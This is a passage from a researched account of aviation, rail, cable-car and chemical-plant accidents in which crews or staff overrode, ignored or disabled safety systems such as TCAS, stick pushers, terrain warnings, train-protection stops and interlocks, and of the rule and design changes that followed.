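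The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had not resolved the conflict either. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". ICAO did warn against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in an annex mainly about technical specifications, which the BFU thought a poor place for an instruction to pilots. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had published the necessary rule, that pilots should follow an advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, but in a 1998 leaflet that had no legal force for either airline.

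Neither crew had practised responding to a TCAS advisory that contradicted a controller. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had never practised any advisories in a simulator, and according to their airline they had never received one in flight. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, which further limited their experience. The Boeing's pilots had practised other advisories in a simulator.

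### The causes and the alternatives

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the advisory. It also named three systemic causes:

- The aviation system had not properly integrated TCAS, and the rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory.
- The air traffic company's management did not ensure that controllers continuously staffed all open workstations at night.
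- The management had for years tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

Several changes would probably have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that it would have been enough for both crews to follow their collision advisories. If the controller had given his order earlier, there would have been no advisories. The BFU concluded that the visual alert would also have prevented them, because it would have given the controller ample time to act.

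There is therefore a strong case that the crew caused the collision by disobeying the collision warning, but the controller's order was not necessarily a bad solution. Either the order or the warning system's instructions could have worked alone. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed the warning system.

### Why TCAS did not reverse the advisories

The version of TCAS on both aircraft, version 7, could reverse an advisory when a crew moved the wrong way. It could have told the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued down. Before doing so, however, the computer had to find all of the following:

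- The predicted separation would be greater in the new direction, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in that direction.
- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.

The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. At Überlingen the two aircraft stayed at almost the same altitude as they descended, so the conditions for a reversal were never met. The computers kept commanding the original manoeuvres, only more strongly.

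Recorded altitudes, which are accurate only to within about 128 feet, suggest that the Tupolev had slipped slightly below the Boeing. When the Boeing's crew obeyed the advisory to descend faster, the gap between the aircraft narrowed. The warning system's logic could strengthen a manoeuvre even after the other crew had made it useless.

Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that dealt with this weakness. Eurocontrol simulated it and found that it would have triggered a reversal and given the aircraft enough separation, provided that the Boeing's crew responded to the new advisory. This is a reasonable assumption because the crew had promptly followed both earlier advisories, though they would have had to change from a descent to a climb with little time left.

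### The same conflict over Japan

Much the same thing had nearly killed several hundred people 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo received an alert that two Japan Air Lines aircraft, a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in level flight, were getting too close. The controller confused their flight numbers and ordered the 747 to descend.

As soon as the 747 started down, its crew received an advisory to climb, but they continued to follow the controller. The DC-10's crew was also descending, following its own advisory. Unlike the crews at Überlingen, these pilots could see each other well enough to take evasive action, and the 747's crew dived to pass underneath. The FAA reports that the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants.

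The near-collision makes it hard to blame Überlingen only on Russian manuals or one crew's limited experience, because pilots from a different airline, trained in a different country, had made the same choice. As with Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, a close call had revealed the problem, but other crews did not learn of it in time. Japanese investigators spent months preparing recommendations to ICAO that pilots should always comply with an advisory, and issued them a few weeks after the collision.

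### The new rule and the new software

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories, unless doing so was too dangerous, even if a controller gave a contrary order before, during or after the advisory. ICAO adopted changes to its procedures in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November 2003. In them, ICAO stressed the importance of following an advisory and never manoeuvring in the opposite direction, and specified what airlines' operations manuals had to contain about TCAS.

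A TCAS advisory therefore takes priority over a controller's instruction, but warnings about the ground, a stall or wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) take priority over TCAS. A maneuver to avoid another aircraft isn't safe if it makes the plane hit the ground or lose lift.

Under ICAO procedures that already existed in 2002, a controller who learns that a crew is following a TCAS advisory must not try to change the aircraft's flight path, and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Because this only works if the controller knows about the advisory, the BFU recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop a way for TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically.

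The software changed more slowly. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, allows additional reversals when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, as happened over Überlingen and Japan. It also replaces the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but they occasionally misunderstood it and did the opposite.

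The new reversal logic lets the system recover when one crew moves the wrong way, but the other crew still has to follow its advisory.

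## Pilots who resisted stall protection or switched off terrain warnings

The pilots at Überlingen had to choose between two sets of instructions, but in the accidents at Staines, Buffalo and Mount Salak, nobody gave the pilots instructions that contradicted the safety system. These pilots resisted the system or shut it off, either by reflex or because they thought it was faulty.

### How a stall happens and how aircraft prevent it

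A wing produces lift as long as air flows smoothly over it, which depends on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the flow separates from the wing, lift falls, drag rises and the pilot loses some control over roll. This is a stall, and it can happen with the engines running normally. Slow flight makes a stall more likely because a slow wing needs a larger angle to hold the aircraft up.

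To recover from a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose until air flows smoothly over the wings again, and the aircraft loses height as a result. Extra power helps but can't end a full stall by itself. Pushing the nose down close to the ground goes against instinct.

Older airliners usually shook noticeably before a stall, and then the nose dropped on its own. The designers of the Trident, a British jet of the 1960s, gave up most of this natural behaviour for efficiency and replaced it with two devices. The stick shaker vibrated the control columns when the wing was still several degrees short of the critical angle. If the pilot did not respond, the stick pusher, a pneumatic ram, pushed the columns forward just before the stall. Either of two sensors could start the shaker, but the pusher needed both to agree, which made a false push much less likely than a false shake.

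Pilots can override both types of protection. The Trident had a lever that shut off the stick pusher. On the later Bombardier Q400, pilots can pull harder than the pusher pushes. The aviation news site FlightGlobal describes this as a deliberate part of the design.

### Staines, 1972

On 18 June 1972 British European Airways (BEA) flight 548, a Trident, took off from London Heathrow for Brussels with 118 people aboard and soon entered cloud. The *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973), published by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reconstructed the flight from its data recorders, timing events in seconds from the start of the take-off run.

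The aircraft climbed too slowly from the start. At second 114, at 162 knots and below 1,800 feet, somebody in the cockpit retracted the droops, hinged sections on the front edge of the wing that make slow flight possible. The minimum speed for doing this was 225 knots. Retracting them raised the stalling speed by about 30 knots, which put the aircraft on the verge of a stall although its speed had not changed.

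At second 116 the pusher lowered the nose, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The push stopped once the angle of attack had fallen, but nobody held the column forward, so the nose came up again. The pusher operated again at seconds 124 and 127. At second 128 one of the crew pulled the lever that shut off the pusher. The nose rose sharply, the aircraft stalled, and at second 150 it hit a field near Staines, killing everyone aboard.

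The inquiry could not establish who had retracted the droops, partly because the aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder. It thought the least unlikely explanation was that the captain, who had severe heart disease and was probably in pain, had mistaken the droop lever for the flap lever.

The inquiry was more certain about the pusher. It concluded that the crew must have shut it off deliberately, and called the decision "inevitable" given what they knew. They had learned to expect the shaker first and the pusher later, as the aircraft gradually slowed. Nobody had told them that retracting the droops too early could set off both almost at once. Their speed would have been safe with the droops extended, and the nose was in a normal position. A warning light for the droops came on, but so did several other alerts, all within about three seconds. When members of the inquiry tried the same situation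 in a simulator, the flying pilot missed the lights, even though they knew what was coming.

The stick pusher deserved more trust than the crew gave it. The inquiry found that it had activated ten times on BEA's Tridents between 1965 and 1973. Only three of these were false activations in flight. Two happened on the same aircraft in February 1966, and the third came after the accident. The stick shaker had a worse record, and the inquiry doubted that pilots had been taught the difference between the two clearly enough.

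Hawker Siddeley, the manufacturer, told the inquiry that the aircraft should have recovered if the crew had extended the droops again before shutting off the pusher, or held the column forward after a push. It should also have recovered if they had let the pusher keep working until the speed reached 200 knots. According to the AAIB report, this last method was technically feasible, but no crew would ever use it in practice. The pusher could have prevented the crash only if the pilots had tolerated repeated dives towards the ground that they could not explain.

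Another BEA crew had almost done the same thing two years earlier. In May 1970, a Trident's stick shaker and stick pusher activated together after take-off because somebody had retracted the slats, that model's equivalent of the droops. The captain decided the warning was false. The co-pilot was turning to pull the override lever when he noticed the slat gauge and extended the slats again. The captain's written report left out most of this, so BEA looked for a mechanical fault, found none and closed the case.

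The inquiry also heard conflicting evidence about pilots' attitude to the system. One captain had asked co-pilots what they would do if the shaker went off, and more than half said they would pull the override lever. But when BEA questioned 21 captains who had seen co-pilots respond to real warnings, all were satisfied with the response. Neither result is reliable, because the co-pilots may have thought the question was about a malfunction, and BEA asked its captains only after the crash.

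### Colgan Air flight 3407, 2009

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the crew had set a switch that makes the stall warning come earlier in icy conditions, but had chosen an approach speed for a wing without ice. They did not notice the speed falling. At 22:16:27, with the plane at 131 knots, the stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected.

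The aircraft was not close to stalling. Shakers usually give a margin of 5 to 7 knots, but the switch had increased this to at least 20. The captain needed to ease the column forward and apply full power. Instead he added some power and, within a second of the warning, pulled back with a force of 37 pounds. The pull raised the angle of attack from 8 to 13 degrees and stalled the wing.

The stick pusher operated at about 22:16:34, 22:16:40 and 22:16:50. The captain pulled back after each push, with forces of 41, 90 and 160 pounds. Meanwhile, the first officer retracted the flaps without an order, which raised the stalling speed. The aircraft crashed into a house about 27 seconds after the stick shaker had started, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

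The NTSB attributed the captain's actions to startle and confusion. He made none of the standard calls and never silenced the autopilot alarm, so he did not seem to be following a practised routine. The NTSB also considered whether he had been trying to recover from a tailplane stall caused by ice. Both pilots had seen a NASA training video that taught pilots to respond to such a stall by pulling back on the control column and reducing the flaps. The NTSB thought this explanation unlikely because none of the symptoms of a tailplane stall had appeared and the captain had never practised the manoeuvre.

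Startle explains the captain's first pull on the control column better than his later ones. He reacted within a second, which left little time for a decision, and he may have just grabbed the column because his hands were already resting on it. The last pull came more than 20 seconds later and is better explained by the NTSB's other conclusion, that he did not recognise the stick pusher's action as a proper step in recovering from a stall.

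The captain had failed several flying tests during his career, but other pilots have reacted the same way. A Colgan instructor estimated that about 75% of pilots who were shown the stick pusher in a simulator tried to override it. In 2004 the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet also pulled back after the pusher activated repeatedly, and crashed.

There is strong evidence that obeying the shaker would have saved the flight. After the accident, another Colgan crew got the same early warning, also with the switch in the icing position. That captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed safely. The evidence that obeying the pusher would have saved the flight is weaker, because the aircraft had already stalled at low altitude when the pusher first activated. The NTSB wrote only that the aircraft "might have recovered" if the captain had let the pusher lower the nose and then responded properly.

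### How terrain warnings work

Stall warnings are for aircraft that are close to losing lift, while terrain warnings are for aircraft that are flying normally but towards the ground, usually because the crew can't see the terrain or don't know where they are.

The basic ground-proximity warning system relies on signs such as a high rate of descent or ground rising quickly beneath the aircraft. It gives little warning of a steep mountainside, because the ground below may be far away until the last moment. The modern version, the terrain awareness and warning system, adds a digital terrain map. It projects the aircraft's path up to two minutes ahead and compares it with the map, allowing for how steeply the aircraft can climb at its current weight and speed. To avoid needless alarms, it searches only a narrow strip on either side of the path when the aircraft is flying straight, and widens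 the search when the aircraft turns.

On the Sukhoi Superjet, a Russian airliner, the spoken warning "Terrain ahead, pull up" means the pilot must climb immediately. "Avoid terrain" means the pilot may have to turn as well as climb. The crew can switch off these forward-looking warnings and keep the basic ones.

### Mount Salak, 2012

On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet had an accident near Jakarta, Indonesia, during a demonstration flight for potential customers. The country's transport safety committee (NTSC) reported its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012). The captain was an experienced test pilot who had supervised the certification tests of the aircraft's type of terrain warning system and taken part in nine of the test flights.

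The crew descended to 6,000 feet, below the minimum safe altitude for the area, and began to circle. Their chart had little information about terrain, and cloud probably hid the mountains. While the aircraft was pointing north-east, over flat land, the captain showed the terrain display to a guest in the cockpit and said there was no problem with terrain at that moment. The guest agreed that it was flat. Conversation then distracted the pilots, and they did not notice that the aircraft had stopped turning and was flying south.

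The first warning, "Terrain ahead, pull up", came about two minutes after that demonstration. "Avoid terrain" followed six times in the next eight seconds, and the co-pilot asked, "What is that?" Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched off the forward-looking system and said, "Maybe … database." This also removed the picture of dangerous ground from the displays. Neither pilot spoke for about 20 seconds. Then the plane came close enough to the ground to set off an alarm that the landing gear was not down. The Superjet hit a nearly vertical ridge 38 seconds after the first warning, and all 45 people aboard died.

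Test pilots from Sukhoi and a Russian research institute later repeated the flight in a simulator, using data from the aircraft's recorder and the same terrain map. The warning system worked properly, and the crew could still avoid the ridge if they took the right action within 24 seconds of the first warning, which was about 14 seconds after the captain switched the system off. Sukhoi had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, and test pilots who expect a warning are likely to respond better than a surprised crew. But even if the real limit was much shorter, the captain would have had time to obey the warning before he switched it off.

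The gap in terrain data that day was in Jakarta's radar system, not on the aircraft. Nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak, so the controller received no warning. The controller was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant and did not notice that the Superjet had vanished until 24 minutes after the impact, by the NTSC's count.

In another Indonesian accident, in 2015, a Trigana Air turboprop flew into a mountain in Papua in cloudy conditions with its terrain warning system disconnected. All 54 people aboard died. Because the system had been bypassed, the crew received no warning that they could have misjudged. FlightGlobal reports that investigators counted the absence of terrain alerts as a direct contributory factor.

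### Reflex, disbelief and a false theory

| Accident | First warning to override | First warning to impact | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staines | About 12 seconds | About 34 seconds | 118 |
| Colgan 3407 | Less than 1 second | About 27 seconds | 50 |
| Mount Salak | 10 seconds | 38 seconds | 45 |

Of these overrides, only the Colgan captain's first pull looks like a reflex. The Staines crew shut off the stick pusher after it had activated three times, which suggests a decision. Startle probably contributed by keeping them from noticing that the droops had retracted, the one fact that would have made the pushes believable.

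The captain at Mount Salak suspected an error in the terrain database but had no evidence of one. Such databases can contain errors, and the system's manual allowed pilots to switch off the forward-looking warnings if they doubted their reliability. But the manual also required immediate action on a red warning. He could have climbed first and investigated the database afterwards.

The Staines crew had a better reason to doubt their safety system than the captain at Mount Salak did, although both systems had activated correctly. A false stick push below 2,000 feet could fly an aircraft into the ground, while obeying a false terrain warning would have meant little more than an unnecessary climb for the Superjet.

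### What changed in training

After the Staines crash, the inquiry recommended teaching pilots how retracting the droops too early causes a stall, why the stick shaker and stick pusher may then operate at almost the same time, and how the two devices differ. It also recommended a lock to stop pilots from retracting the droops at too low a speed.

The Colgan investigation found a problem with airlines' existing stall training. Pilots practised recovering at the first warning of a stall, and examiners expected them to lose as little height as possible. This encouraged them to rely on power and hold the nose up, which does not work once the wing has stalled. They also knew when the exercise was coming and flew it by hand, so they never experienced in training an autopilot suddenly disconnecting as the stick shaker went off. The NTSB recommended training in full, unexpected stalls, and simulator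 practice with the stick pusher for all pilots of aircraft that have one. Colgan introduced pusher training after the accident.

Sukhoi retrained all its test pilots on minimum safe altitudes, demonstration flights near mountains and how to respond to terrain warnings. The captain at Mount Salak already knew the warning system well, so more technical knowledge would probably not have helped him. He needed the habit of acting on a terrain warning before trying to explain it.

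## Cancelled train stops, a blocked cable-car brake and a bypassed chemical interlock

The pilots at Staines, Buffalo and Mount Salak had seconds to judge a warning in flight, but a driver whose train has just stopped automatically has all the time he needs. At Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn and Bad Aibling in Germany, and on a British roller coaster, staff still sent trains on without finding out why the equipment was holding them. On an Italian cable car and in an American chemical plant, staff physically disabled a safety system that was getting in the way of their work.

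### Two automatic stops in two minutes

PZB, the protection system on the line at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn, acts at fixed points, where magnets beside the track, linked to the signals, trigger equipment on the train. If a signal ahead shows stop, the driver first has to press a button to confirm the advance warning. Closer to the signal, the equipment checks that the train is slowing down enough. It then brakes any train that passes the signal without permission.

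The line has a single track, so trains travelling in opposite directions can pass only at stations. On 14 February 2022 a train from Munich was about ten minutes late because of a faulty level crossing. The dispatcher (or signaller), who controls the signals, therefore moved the meeting point from Icking to the next station, Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn. There is no record that anyone told the driver of the oncoming train. The rules did not require it, and such changes were common on this network.

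The train's recorder shows what happened next and is the basis for the full German accident report, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 14.02.2022, Bf Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn* (2025). Shortly before the station, the driver was travelling at 47 km/h where PZB allowed 45. The signal ahead had probably just cleared, but PZB keeps enforcing the lower speed for some distance afterwards, so it stopped the train. The driver pressed the release button three seconds later and drove on twelve seconds after stopping.

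He made his normal stop at the platform and then set off against a red signal. PZB stopped the train 17 metres beyond it. This time he pressed the button after two seconds and drove on after 16. The train reached 68 km/h, and although he seems to have braked at the last moment, it was still travelling at 57 km/h when it hit the train from Munich.

The system first stopped the train for going 2 km/h too fast, with nothing in the way, and then for passing a red signal that protected an oncoming train. Both times the cab display lit a red lamp and two other lights and sounded a horn, without indicating the cause. Newer versions of the equipment show the reason as text. The investigators think the driver probably mistook the second stop for a repeat of the first and did not realise he had passed a red signal. This fits the short gap between the stops and his similar reaction to both, but they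 say they could not establish his reasons with certainty.

### A rule the driver knew

After any PZB stop, the driver must call the dispatcher immediately, and together they must work out where the stop happened. If it was not at a stop signal, the dispatcher's spoken consent is enough to continue. If the train has passed a stop signal, the driver needs a formal order. The procedure therefore works even if the driver misjudges the cause, as long as he calls.

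The signal ahead of the train from Munich changed to stop when the train was about 50 metres away, because the signalling had detected the other train where it should not have been. The driver braked, PZB also intervened, and the train stopped. He then pressed the same release button, which is normal practice because it silences the horn, and was speaking to the dispatcher about six seconds after stopping. Fifteen seconds into the call, he reported a train coming towards him. The other driver broke the rules at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn by moving off without calling the dispatcher, not by pressing the button.

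Lack of training is an unlikely explanation. The driver had handled PZB stops correctly in a simulator five months earlier, an inspector had ridden with him in January, and he had attended a class on operating rules five days before the accident. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung suggests that he may have released such stops quickly in the past without consequences, or had unpleasant conversations with dispatchers after reporting them. These are only possibilities. The agency also makes the better-supported point that if the journey had ended safely after the first stop, his breach of the rules would probably have gone unnoticed.

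The train's design made the breach easy. Its brakes received their commands electronically, not through an air pipe that had to be kept full, so the train could leave within seconds of an automatic stop. The driver could even release the brakes once the train had slowed to about 30 km/h, before it had stopped, although the rules forbade this. The equipment did not make him wait or check whether he had called anyone.

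The dispatcher could not have caught the mistake either, because the alarm showing that the train had run through a set of points did not reach him until about the time of the collision. The remote-control equipment sent its messages one at a time.

Passing a red signal is a familiar mistake on railways, and PZB is designed to limit its consequences. The Munich S-Bahn, the suburban network that employed both drivers, recorded 172 cases from 2017 to 2021. In 81 of them the driver had started against a red signal, as at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn. The figures do not include how often drivers then continued without permission, which is needed to judge how well the rule worked.

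### The recommendation of 2015 and the decision of 2025

Similar behaviour by a driver had already led to a collision between a freight train and a passenger train at Mannheim's main station on 1 August 2014, seriously injuring four people. In 2015 the investigators' predecessor organisation recommended continuous training in how to deal with PZB stops. It also asked the railways to examine whether they could upgrade the equipment on trains so that drivers contacted the dispatcher before moving again.

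As far as the investigators know, no technical change followed before the 2022 accident. Industry associations argued that another protection system would eventually replace PZB and would not let a driver simply carry on. In the meantime, the railways relied on training and other organisational measures. The associations' argument was a reasonable one against spending heavily on equipment that would soon be replaced, but PZB was still in use seven years later, and the investigators expect it to remain so for some time.

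On 23 April 2022, ten weeks after Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn, a driver at Hanau passed a stop signal, released the automatic stop and continued without contacting the dispatcher. Only the dispatcher's immediate emergency order prevented a collision with a passenger train. That June, investigators recommended changing the equipment so that drivers must take enough time after an automatic stop to think and follow the procedure.

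DB Regio, which operated the Munich trains, had acted sooner. Within a week of the accident it banned drivers from releasing a PZB stop while the train was still moving, and required them to submit a form giving the reason for each stop and the type of permission they had received. Most other operators have since introduced something similar. The form makes breaches easier to find later and may make drivers think about the rule. But drivers fill it in at the next stop or at the end of the journey, which is too late to prevent a collision on the way.

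The national railway regulator, the Federal Railway Authority, set up a working group in September 2022. In February 2025 it decided to start with non-technical measures, monitor whether they worked, and consider technical ones if they did not. According to *Train collision at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn station on 14/02/2022*, the authorities were still dealing with the investigators' recommendations in November 2025.

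There was already some evidence that the non-technical measures were not enough. *Betriebliche Information 2024.03* (2024), a staff notice from the rail services company DB Fahrwegdienste, says that the company and the regulator had both examined train recorder data and found that drivers did not always follow the rules after a PZB stop. Communication with the dispatcher was one of the main problems. The notice gives no rate, so it can't show whether behaviour had improved since 2022. The company's current form, *Meldezettel für PZB-Unregelmäßigkeiten* (2026), still relies on the driver to record the reason for the stop and the dispatcher's consent.

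### Bad Aibling: a signal that would not clear

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on on the single track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, also in Bavaria, after the dispatcher overrode the safety system. Eleven people died that day and a twelfth died two months later. Nearly 90 others were injured.

One dispatcher controlled both stations. The westbound train was supposed to wait at Kolbermoor for the other train to pass. The dispatcher had mistakenly given it a clear signal to leave, probably when he accepted it from the neighbouring dispatcher at 6:29, and had then forgotten about the signal. This account comes from the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018).

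The eastbound train reached Bad Aibling about five minutes late, at 6:42. When the dispatcher tried to clear its signal, nothing happened. The interlocking, which prevents conflicting signals from being clear at the same time, was working correctly and had reserved the line for the westbound train. The dispatcher assumed the equipment was faulty. He used a substitute signal, a separate light that allows a train to pass a red or defective signal, and the eastbound train left at 6:43. He also used a substitute signal at a second red signal further along the line.

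At 6:45 the westbound train left Kolbermoor on time with a clear signal. The trains collided on the single track just under two minutes later. If the dispatcher had left the first signal at red, the eastbound train would have stayed in the station and the two could not have collided.

The substitute signal keeps a single signal defect from blocking a line. Shortly after the accident, the trade magazine Railway Gazette wrote that a train passing such a signal had to travel at restricted speed, but the investigators found no significant speed restriction. They knew of only two European countries, Germany and Austria, where a dispatcher could switch on such a signal without conditions such as requiring the driver to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they could see.

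Jörn Pachl, a railway professor whose university carried out the human-factors analysis for the investigation, makes the same criticism in an article for railway staff, *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling* (2019). He notes that foreign experts are often surprised that a dispatcher could bypass all of the German railways' elaborate protections with a single action. Each use was recorded only by a counter.

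This counter also shows that dispatchers at Bad Aibling had used substitute signals only 12 times in the three months up to the accident, which rules out careless habit as an explanation for the collision. Two of those uses were for the eastbound train that morning, two were for a train that had broken down on the same stretch of line, and the investigators found plausible reasons for the rest. Staff rarely used this override and normally used it properly, whereas quick releases may have become a habit for the driver at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn.

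### Why the dispatcher took a refusal for a fault

The control panel did not show why the signal would not clear, so the dispatcher had to work it out from the lamps. On the neighbouring section, between Heufeld and Bad Aibling, a yellow band lit up along the track when the dispatcher had set a route, but on this stretch, between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, the track stayed dark. A lamp near the controls for the eastbound train showed that the line was reserved, but not for which direction.

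The panel did show the clear signal for the westbound train, which was evidence of the dispatcher's mistake, in another area at the top right. The button for activating substitute signals was just above it, so he had to reach past the signal display to press the button.

A 1984 directive from the state railway required lines of this kind to have direction indicators and a control that the dispatcher had to operate to change the permitted direction. Existing installations had to comply only as funds allowed, with no deadline. Bad Aibling's equipment dated from 1977, and nobody had upgraded it. The investigators concluded that the indicators and the control would have helped to prevent the accident.

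The rulebook had a gap at the same point. Before using a substitute signal, the dispatcher had to check that the line was clear. He did not do this correctly, but the instructions were hard to apply because they were written mainly for trains following one another. The first section of track was empty when he let the eastbound train in, and the rule that a train already authorised from the other direction also blocks the line appeared only in a definition in an annex. The local instructions were also incomplete or wrong.

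Another flaw in the rules was that they covered how a dispatcher should handle a fault, but not how to establish that there was one. Pachl contrasts this with the Swiss rulebook, under which dispatchers must first assume that they have forgotten something or that there is an operational reason for the red signal. They may treat it as a fault only after ruling these out. Pachl adds that dispatchers made their decisive mistakes at this stage in two other German incidents in 2017, including a collision near Meerbusch in December.

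The dispatcher had also been playing a game on his phone. Pachl argues that the criminal court that convicted him concentrated too much on the game. The distraction does not explain why every later chance to catch the mistake failed. The investigators could not determine whether he would have remembered the westbound train if he had not been playing.

He realised his mistake before the trains met and made an emergency call, then a second when the drivers did not react. Both times he pressed the button that called track workers and neighbouring dispatchers, which did not reach trains. In his annual refresher training, staff usually practised the call to trains and only talked about the other one. The investigators calculated from the time of the first call and the trains' stopping distances that pressing the right button could have prevented the collision.

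In 2018 DB Netz, the company responsible for the track, adopted the Swiss rule on identifying faults almost word for word. It also required the driver of the first train that passes a red signal with special permission to go slowly enough to stop for any visible obstacle. A dispatcher can still make the same mistake under this requirement, but the drivers have a better chance of surviving it. The investigators also suggested equipment that would block the substitute signal whenever a train has permission to come the other way.

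### The Smiler

Staff at the Alton Towers theme park in England made a similar assumption on 2 June 2015. The Smiler, a roller coaster, runs several trains at once, and its control system allows only one train at a time into each section of track, called a block. An empty test train had stopped partway round the circuit. The control system detected that the block was occupied and held back a train carrying 16 passengers. The engineers did not realise that the test train was there, so they thought the stop was an error and overrode it. The passenger train ran into the empty one, and two passengers each lost a leg.

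Britain's Health and Safety Executive found no fault in the track, the cars or the control system. It blamed the lack of detailed, robust arrangements for making safety-critical decisions. The park had not made sure that engineers reliably confirmed where every train was, such as by counting the trains or walking the track, before they cancelled the stop.

### The Mottarone cable car

At Bad Aibling and Alton Towers, staff misunderstood why the safety system had stopped a train and overrode that one stop. On the cable car from Stresa to the summit of Mottarone, in northern Italy, staff disabled a safety brake and left it disabled while passengers travelled.

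In this type of cable car, the cabin hangs from a fixed support cable, and a haul cable pulls it along. An emergency brake on the cabin grips the support cable if the haul cable fails. Hydraulic pressure holds the brake open, so a loss of pressure closes it. This design is cautious because a defect in the brake stops the cabin instead of leaving it unprotected.

In spring 2021 the brake kept engaging although the haul cable was intact. When repairs did not solve the problem, staff fitted fork-shaped metal clamps that held the brake open. The rules allowed these clamps for moving empty cabins but prohibited them with passengers on board. The head of operations admitted to prosecutors that he had left them on to avoid further interruptions.

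On 23 May 2021 the haul cable broke as a cabin was about to enter the top station. The cabin's brake was clamped open, so it ran backwards down the support cable at more than 100 km/h, came off at a pylon and fell to the ground. Fourteen of the 15 people aboard died, and the survivor was a five-year-old boy.

After weeks of false stops, staff had good reason to expect another. But the false stops were evidence only about the state of the brake, and did not make the haul cable any less likely to break. The head of operations said he had never imagined the cable could break. Experts later found that it had been deteriorating near its end fitting.

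A working brake would have gripped the support cable as soon as the haul cable failed, while the cabin was still moving slowly near the station. The brake was defective and might not have worked perfectly, but its known defect was that it closed too readily. The staff could also have kept passengers safe by closing the cable car until they had repaired the brake.

The rule against carrying passengers with the clamps fitted failed because it depended on the people who wanted to keep the cable car running. The cabin could leave the station just as easily with the clamps on.

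### The wrong reactor at Formosa Plastics

On 23 April 2004 an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and seriously injured three. The factory made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable, under pressure in large reactors. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and reconstructed what had probably happened.

An operator had washed an empty reactor from the upper floor and had to go downstairs to open a valve at the bottom and drain the water. The reactors stood in similar-looking groups, and at the foot of the stairs he apparently turned the wrong way and went to the matching reactor in another group. That reactor was full and in the middle of a reaction.

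The bottom valve would not open because an interlock was designed to keep it closed when the reactor was under pressure. The operator presumably believed that the reactor above him was empty, so he had no reason to expect pressure and could easily have thought that the valve was faulty. He disconnected the valve's normal air supply and attached an emergency air hose, which bypassed the interlock and opened the valve. Vinyl chloride poured into the building. Some workers stayed to try to control the release, and a few minutes later the vapour exploded.

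The hose was meant for emergencies in which the pressure in a reactor rose dangerously and operators might need to transfer some of its contents to another reactor. The interlock would prevent them from opening the valve, so an earlier owner of the plant had provided the hose to bypass it. A supervisor had to authorise its use, but operators could connect it without a key or code. The lower floor had no display showing which reactors were in use, and the operator had no convenient way to ask colleagues upstairs.

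The company had reason to know about this weak point. The earlier owner had recognised in its hazard reviews that somebody might open the valve on a working reactor. Operators had made related mistakes at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in 2003 and at Illiopolis two months before the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board criticised the reliance on a written procedure to control a potentially catastrophic hazard.

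### What the equipment checked and what it left to people

In each of these accidents, the safety system responded to a physical condition, such as an occupied track or a pressurised reactor, but operators could override it without a comparable check.

| Override | Intended use | What the equipment checked | What only a procedure checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release button, Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn | Releasing the brakes after an automatic stop | The train had slowed down enough | The driver had called the dispatcher and had permission to continue |
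| Substitute signal, Bad Aibling | Moving trains past a red or defective signal | The points were locked; at the second signal, there was a train in the section before it | No train was coming the other way |
| Brake clamps, Mottarone | Moving empty cabins | Nothing | The cabin was empty |
| Emergency air hose, Illiopolis | Emptying a reactor in an emergency | Nothing | There was a real emergency and a supervisor had agreed |

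At Bad Aibling, the interlocking already contained the information needed to prevent the accident. It kept the main signal at red because of the westbound train, but let the dispatcher switch on the substitute signal beside it.

A written procedure is weak protection here because people apply it with the same beliefs that led them to the override. A driver who thinks an automatic stop was trivial sees little need for a phone call. At Illiopolis, asking for permission might not have helped either. If the operator had reported a stuck valve on the empty reactor he thought he was under, a supervisor who stayed upstairs could have agreed in good faith. A second person is useful only if they have information the first lacks. The dispatcher at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn would have had such information once the dispatcher and driver had worked out where the train was.

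Giving an override its own interlock can defeat the override's purpose. If a faulty sensor is keeping a signal at red, a substitute signal that depends on the same sensor will not work either. Railway Gazette also warned of a vicious circle of growing complexity and cost if substitute signals needed their own protection. These objections do not apply equally to every case. The check that the investigators proposed for Bad Aibling would have used the interlocking's record of which signals were clear, which could still be reliable when a track sensor was not. The clamps at Mottarone were never meant for use with passengers, so a device that kept a clamped cabin from leaving with people aboard would not have prevented any legitimate use.

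## Which protections were disabled at Chernobyl and whether it mattered

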